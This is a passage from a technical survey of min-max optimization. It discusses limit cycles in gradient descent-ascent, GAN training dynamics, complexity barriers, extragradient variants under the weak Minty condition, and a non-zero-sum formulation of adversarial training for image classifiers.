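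*PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (Mourrat, 2026) presents a far better-behaved zero-sum game that still has cycles. A function satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition if its height above the minimum is at most a constant times the squared norm of its gradient. Every critical point is then a global minimum, and gradient descent converges quickly even if the function is not convex. Mourrat's game satisfies this condition in x, and in y with the sign reversed. It has a unique saddle point, and paths that start near it converge to it, but the mean dynamics cycle forever if they start in a region farther out. However, these cycles do not attract nearby paths, and the proof covers only continuous time.

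In October 2026, Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, supplied an attracting cycle. Here only the maximizer's problem has to satisfy the PŁ condition. The construction starts from

√2 u·a − ‖a‖²,

where the minimizer chooses u and the maximizer chooses a, both points in the plane. The best a is u/√2, which makes the minimizer's worst case ‖u‖²/2, a simple bowl. In this game the dynamics spiral into the solution. Ha then gave the maximizer a second pair of variables, b, and subtracted ‖R(a, b)‖²/2, with a function R designed to keep the players moving. For any a, the maximizer can choose b so that R is zero, so the worst case is still the same bowl. But if the players start near the cycle, u keeps going around a circle of radius 1. With small, equal steps for both players, gradient descent-ascent never gets closer than 1/2 to the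 bottom of the bowl.

This game does have a saddle point at u = 0 and a = 0 with a suitable b. Since the cycle attracts the mean dynamics, the 2021 theorem implies that extragradient with small, shrinking steps would also get caught in the cycle.

Giving the maximizer larger steps than the minimizer can help, but Ha proved that the necessary ratio of step sizes can be large. Let κ be the objective's smoothness constant divided by the constant in the PŁ condition. If the step-size ratio is fixed well below κ², gradient descent-ascent can stay away from the solution in a rescaled version of the game.

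### Do such cycles occur in real training?

Hsieh and colleagues called this an open question. They wrote that they were not suggesting that the algorithms always fail, or that spurious cycles are the main reason GAN training fails. Their published abstract mentions only "a potential pitfall", but a version on Mertikopoulos's website connects the result to the "formidable difficulty of training GANs".

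Cevher (2021) went further still in the abstract of a talk on 30 September 2021, *Optimization Challenges in Adversarial Machine Learning*. He wrote that GANs, robust reinforcement learning and distributionally robust learning "contain spurious attractors that do not include any stationary points", and that unavoidable convergence failures "could explain the stagnation in their progress". The theorems do not support the first claim, because they establish only what happens if an attractor exists. The examples show that some objectives have one, but not that the objectives of these applications do.

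If a spurious attractor is causing unstable training, the networks should keep cycling as the steps get smaller, their gradients should stay away from zero, and switching to extragradient should not prevent the cycling. Instability alone would not be enough to identify a spurious attractor as the cause.

In *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained a GAN on the CIFAR10 photographs, using a generator that only shifted random noise and a one-layer logistic discriminator. With a constant step size of 0.2, gradient descent-ascent spiralled outward and its alternating version settled into a cycle, but extragradient converged. The three methods behave the same way on xy. The cycle therefore depended on the algorithm, unlike the spurious attractors of the 2021 paper.

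Grimmer and colleagues also objected to studying algorithms in the limit of vanishing step size, because training uses positive step sizes and different methods can behave differently at any of them. In the almost bilinear game, this difference determines the outcome only when the step size exceeds roughly ε. For a real GAN, one would compare the step size with how strongly the objective itself pushes the networks outward or inward as they rotate.

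In larger networks, the best direct evidence suggests that rotation dies out. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) trained two kinds of GAN on a mixture of Gaussians, MNIST and CIFAR10, using Adam and an extragradient version of it. They drew a straight line from the weights early in training to the weights at the end, and at points along it measured the angle between the line and the players' combined gradient. The gradient would be parallel to the line if the networks were heading straight for the final point, and perpendicular if they were only circling it. They found substantial rotation around stable critical points, but training still reached those points. *Limited-Memory LRSGA*, a 2025 paper on a new GAN optimizer, also describes "lightly damped rotational dynamics" as common in adversarial training.

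The points that Berard and colleagues found were stable but were not local Nash equilibria. The generator could have lowered its loss if the discriminator had been held fixed, but the discriminator's updates kept it in place. The "forsaken" point in the second game is stable in a similar way. Berard and colleagues' GANs still produced good samples, which suggests that failing to reach a Nash equilibrium may matter less in practice than failing to converge.

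More recent work also casts doubt on the idea that convergence failures have held GANs back. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) disputed the common belief that GANs are hard to train. They added regularization to the loss, proved that training converges if it starts close enough to a solution, and dropped the usual tricks. Their model outperformed StyleGAN2, a widely used earlier GAN, on several image datasets. Their proof does not rule out cycles farther from a solution, but any such cycles evidently did not prevent good results in these experiments.

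## Can a different algorithm or a different objective avoid these failures?

No efficient algorithm works for every objective, so any remedy has to exploit some special property of the objective. Since 2021, Cevher and his co-authors have designed algorithms for objectives whose gradients point the wrong way only to a limited degree. For adversarial training, they have also given the attacker a different objective from the classifier's.

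### What no algorithm can do

In 2021 Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that even approximate critical points can be hard to find when the players' constraints are linked, so that one player's choice limits the other's. Their proof does not cover GANs and adversarial training, where each player has its own constraints. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding such points is PPAD-hard in this case too, even when every variable ranges from 0 to 1.

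PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In the standard example, a short program describes a huge collection of one-way paths. Given the start of one path, the task is to find any other start or end. The given path must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps, and no known algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, including finding Nash equilibria of finite two-player games.

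*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proved a lower bound without relying on any unproved assumption. With d variables per player, the number of times an algorithm must query the objective's value or gradient can grow exponentially with d, even if the required accuracy ε shrinks only polynomially. In minimization, about 1/ε² queries are enough. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) showed that even with one variable per player, a deterministic algorithm may need on the order of 1/√ε queries, which rules out anything like bisection, where every few queries add a digit of accuracy.

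Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, found that in a quadratic game on a box where some of the solutions form a closed loop, no continuous update rule, however much computation it uses, can both leave every solution in place and make the whole set of solutions a stable global attractor.

These are all worst-case results about functions on boxes. They do not show that a typical GAN is hard to train.

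### The weak Minty condition

Let F = −V = (∇xΦ, −∇yΦ), so that gradient descent-ascent steps along −F. When the variables are unconstrained, the weak Minty condition requires a critical point z* such that

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ ρ‖F(z)‖² for every z.

The inner product on the left is positive when a small step along −F(z) brings the players closer to z*. If ρ = 0, such a step never points away from z*, so the mean dynamics never increase the distance to z* and no cycle can attract paths from the inside. The bilinear game xy satisfies the condition with ρ = 0, since its inner product is zero everywhere. A negative ρ lets these steps point away from z* to a limited degree, which is enough for attracting cycles to appear.

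Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan introduced the condition in 2021 together with EG+, a version of extragradient whose actual step is shorter than its trial step:

z̄ = z − γF(z), then z⁺ = z − αγF(z̄).

They used γ = 1/L and α = 1/2, where L bounds how much F can change per unit of distance, and proved convergence for ρ above −1/(8L). *Escaping limit cycles* (ICLR 2022), by Pethick, Latafat, Cevher and colleagues, widened the range to ρ above −1/(2L) and extended the method to constrained problems.

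The core of their argument is short. If γ is at most 1/L, then F(z̄) differs from F(z) by at most ‖F(z)‖, and expanding the square gives ⟨F(z̄), F(z)⟩ ≥ ½‖F(z̄)‖². Combining this with the weak Minty condition at the trial point, and using z − z̄ = γF(z), gives

⟨F(z̄), z − z*⟩ ≥ (ρ + γ/2)‖F(z̄)‖².

So the gradient from the trial point leads towards z* if the trial step is long enough (γ > −2ρ), even if the gradient at z leads away. The actual step then reduces the distance to z* if it is short enough not to overshoot (α < 1 + 2ρ/γ). Ordinary extragradient has α = 1, so this argument doesn't cover it when ρ is negative.

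Pethick and colleagues also showed that these limits are tight for a trial step of 1/L. Their example is

Φ(x, y) = axy + (b/2)(x² − y²), with a > 0 and b < 0.

Here each step multiplies the squared distance to the origin by 1 − 2α(1 + c)(1 − 2c − α), where c = −ρL. If a and b give ρ = −1/(3L), the distance shrinks only when α is below 1/3.

| Actual step as a fraction of the trial step (α) | Factor on squared distance per step |
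|---|---|
| 1 (extragradient) | 2.78 |
| 1/2 (the original EG+) | 1.22 |
| 1/4 | 0.94 |

With α = 1/4, the method converges to the origin. This is a critical point, but because b is negative, it is not a saddle point. The weak Minty condition guarantees only convergence to a critical point.

### Choosing the trial step from local curvature

L must bound how fast F changes everywhere, so a step of 1/L can be far too short where F changes more slowly. CurvatureEG+, the most flexible algorithm in the 2022 paper, measures how fast F is changing at the current point. It tries a step slightly shorter than the inverse of that rate and shortens it further if F changes too much on the way. It also sets the length of the actual step from the gradients it has just computed. The proof needs the bound on F's rate of change only between the current point and the trial point, so the requirement becomes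 γ > −2ρ for the trial steps the algorithm actually takes.

On the "forsaken" example of Hsieh and colleagues, EG+ ends up on the attracting cycle, while CurvatureEG+ reached the critical point from the starting points Pethick and colleagues tried. No theorem explains this success. In that game −1/(2L) is about −0.04 and ρ is below −0.478, so the guarantee for CurvatureEG+ would require every trial step to be longer than about 0.96. Near the critical point, however, its rule allows steps of at most 0.70.

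The 2021 theorem covers only algorithms whose steps all shrink to zero, so it does not rule out escaping the cycle with other algorithms. If ρ is negative, trial steps that shrink to zero eventually violate the condition γ > −2ρ. CurvatureEG+ instead keeps its trial steps long. If only the actual steps shrink, a noiseless algorithm follows dz/dt = V(z + γV(z)) rather than the mean dynamics dz/dt = V(z), and the two equations can have different attractors.

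Pethick and colleagues tested this distinction on a game with a true saddle point at the origin:

Φ(x, y) = xy + ψ(x) − ψ(y), with ψ(z) = z²/3 − z⁴/3 + 2z⁶/21,

where both numbers stay between −4/3 and 4/3. The mean dynamics of the unconstrained game have an attracting cycle around the saddle point. On the box, ρ is about −0.12 and −1/(2L) about −0.165, so the convergence theorem applies. Without noise, all the methods they tried converged, including extragradient with a constant step. They then added noise to the gradients. Extragradient with both steps shrinking got caught in a cycle, but a version that shrank only the actual step escaped. They offered the second version as a heuristic, without a proof for noisy gradients.

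It is hard to know whether the condition holds for neural networks. Checking it directly would require a solution z*, which the algorithm is meant to find, and a comparison with the gradient at every other point.

### Tests on GANs

*Stable Nonconvex-Nonconcave Training via Linear Interpolation* (Pethick, Xie and Cevher, 2023) studies a simpler way to stabilize training, which is to run an optimizer for several steps and then move only part of the way from the old point to the new one. On the objective xy, several steps of gradient descent-ascent move the players along a nearly circular path. If they have not gone too far around, the midpoint between start and finish lies inside the circle, closer to the solution.

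Pethick, Xie and Cevher studied the Lookahead method, which other researchers had already applied to GANs. They proved that it converges with two inner steps of gradient descent-ascent under a stricter relative of the weak Minty condition. The stricter condition compares every pair of points, whereas weak Minty compares each point with a solution. Lookahead can fail to converge with more inner steps. They also proposed RAPP, which approximates a proximal point step by repeatedly recomputing the gradient at the latest trial point and applying it from the original point. It then moves part of the way to the last trial point. With two inner steps and no constraints, RAPP is the same as EG+. With more inner steps, RAPP has a guarantee for the final point, whereas the known rates for EG+ concern the best point along the way.

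They trained GANs on CIFAR10 and scored them by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. Every method used the same number of gradient computations, so those that use several gradients per update made fewer updates.

| Basic optimizer | Alone | With an extragradient step | With Lookahead | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | 19.36 | 18.94 | 16.87 | 16.91 |
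| Adam | 21.04 | 18.23 | 17.63 | 15.88 |

RAPP scored 17.76. Adam alone eventually diverged, and adding Lookahead prevented this. But EG+, the method most closely tied to the weak Minty theory, scored 19.35, about the same as gradient descent-ascent, and its results varied much more between runs. The table gives each method's best score during training, so it does not show how much a run deteriorated afterwards. Pethick, Xie and Cevher were not trying to beat the best GANs of the time, and they did not measure whether their networks satisfied the condition in the theorems. The experiments support partial steps as a practical aid but do not establish why they work.

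Momentum is another setting that behaves differently with two players. The heavy-ball method adds β times the previous move to each new step. Feng, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games*, a paper Cevher co-wrote, analysed it near a local equilibrium where the interaction between the players dominates. For simultaneous updates, they found a bound on the step size proportional to

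(1 − β)²/(1 + β).

Reducing β from 0.9 to 0 makes the permitted range 190 times as wide, and reducing it further to −0.5 widens the range by another factor of 4.5. In minimization, by contrast, larger momentum widens the range. But if the steps are small enough, some positive momentum still gives the fastest local convergence.

These results concern a differential equation that approximates the algorithm without gradient noise, and they do not establish whether it reaches the equilibrium from far away. On a variant of the "forsaken" game, the heavy-ball method still ended up on cycles. Feng and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR10 using Adam with different amounts of momentum. Runs with less momentum passed through regions with smaller gradients and had better FID scores, as did runs that updated the players in turn instead of simultaneously.

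### A different objective for the attacker

Adversarial training has a problem that no optimizer can fix, because it comes from the loss. The classifier tries to avoid mistakes and the attacker tries to cause them, but a mistake is a yes-or-no outcome with no useful gradient. In practice, both use the cross-entropy loss instead, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this substitution makes sense for the classifier but not for the attacker. Cevher was a co-author, and Fabian Latorre, then in his laboratory, was joint first author with Alexander Robey.

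Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error it replaces, so a classifier that minimizes it also lowers the limit on the error. Maximizing cross-entropy doesn't guarantee that an attacker increases the error, because the bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

Suppose there are ten classes, and one perturbation leaves the correct class with probability 0.11 and every other class with 0.10 or less. The prediction is still right, but the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, which makes the prediction wrong with a loss of 0.71. An attacker maximizing cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation and misses the error that the second would have caused.

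The same thing can happen with a simple linear classifier. In an example from the paper, the input is the point (0, −1), the three class scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input by a distance of 0.8. Moving it straight up to (0, −0.2) maximizes cross-entropy, but the scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still right. Moving it diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43) gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly picks the third class. An attacker that maximizes cross-entropy exactly misses this error, so a better optimizer would not help.

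Robey and colleagues gave the attacker the margin instead. If b is the correct class and h_x(a + δ)ⱼ is the score of class j, the attacker solves

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and j ≠ b of h_x(a + δ)ⱼ − h_x(a + δ)_b.

Some permitted perturbation causes an error if the maximum margin is positive, and none does if it is negative. The margin for each wrong class has usable gradients, so the attacker can run a separate attack towards each class and keep the best result. Robey and colleagues called this the best targeted attack, or BETA. The classifier then takes a descent step on the cross-entropy at the perturbation BETA found. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker maximizes the margin while the classifier minimizes the cross-entropy.

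The guarantee assumes that the attacker finds the global maximum, which gradient ascent on a neural network may not do. The classifier's update also loses the justification it had in the zero-sum game when the worst perturbation was unique. In the new game, the perturbation no longer maximizes the loss that the classifier minimizes, so the full gradient has an extra term for how the perturbation changes with the weights, which BETA training omits. This term vanishes for pixels held at the edge of their allowed range, but not necessarily for the others.

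### Does it stop robust overfitting?

The main benefit in the experiments was a reduction in robust overfitting. In standard adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR10 and attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used. TRADES and MART in the table are established variants of adversarial training.

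| Training method | Attack steps in training | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (PGD) | 10 | 46.74% | 39.90% |
| TRADES | 10 | 47.85% | 42.31% |
| MART | 10 | 49.08% | 41.12% |
| BETA | 10 | 45.67% | 45.39% |
| BETA | 20 | 49.96% | 48.67% |

*Accuracy on test images under a 10-step PGD attack.*

With ten attack steps, BETA kept almost all of its accuracy to the end of training, but its peak was slightly lower than the standard method's. Anyone who saves the best checkpoint, as many practitioners do, therefore gains little. With 20 steps, BETA reached the highest peak in the table and then lost 1.3 points. In a University of Warwick talk on *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher made a stronger claim: "No Robust Overfitting occurs!" According to his slides, the work won a best paper award at AdvML, an adversarial machine learning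 event at ICML 2023.

The size of the advantage also depends on the attack used for testing. At the last checkpoint, 10-step BETA training led standard training by 5.5 points under 10-step PGD, but by only 1.5 points under APGD, an attack that adjusts its own step sizes.

Robey and colleagues attributed robust overfitting to the attacker's use of the wrong loss. Their comparison does not isolate that cause, because BETA also runs nine targeted attacks on each CIFAR10 image, while standard adversarial training runs one attack. A fairer test would give a cross-entropy attacker the same number of attempts. The extra attacks make BETA training much slower, and their number grows with the number of classes, so a dataset with 1,000 classes would need 999 attacks per image.

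BETA is easier to justify for testing finished classifiers, because each image has to be attacked only once. On nine of the most robust CIFAR10 models available, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and it ran about five times as fast. AutoAttack found slightly more errors than BETA on every model, as did APGD-T, an existing targeted attack, on all but one, where it tied with BETA. Researchers therefore already had a good substitute for plain cross-entropy when designing attacks, and the new contribution was mainly to explain why a substitute was needed and to use one in training.
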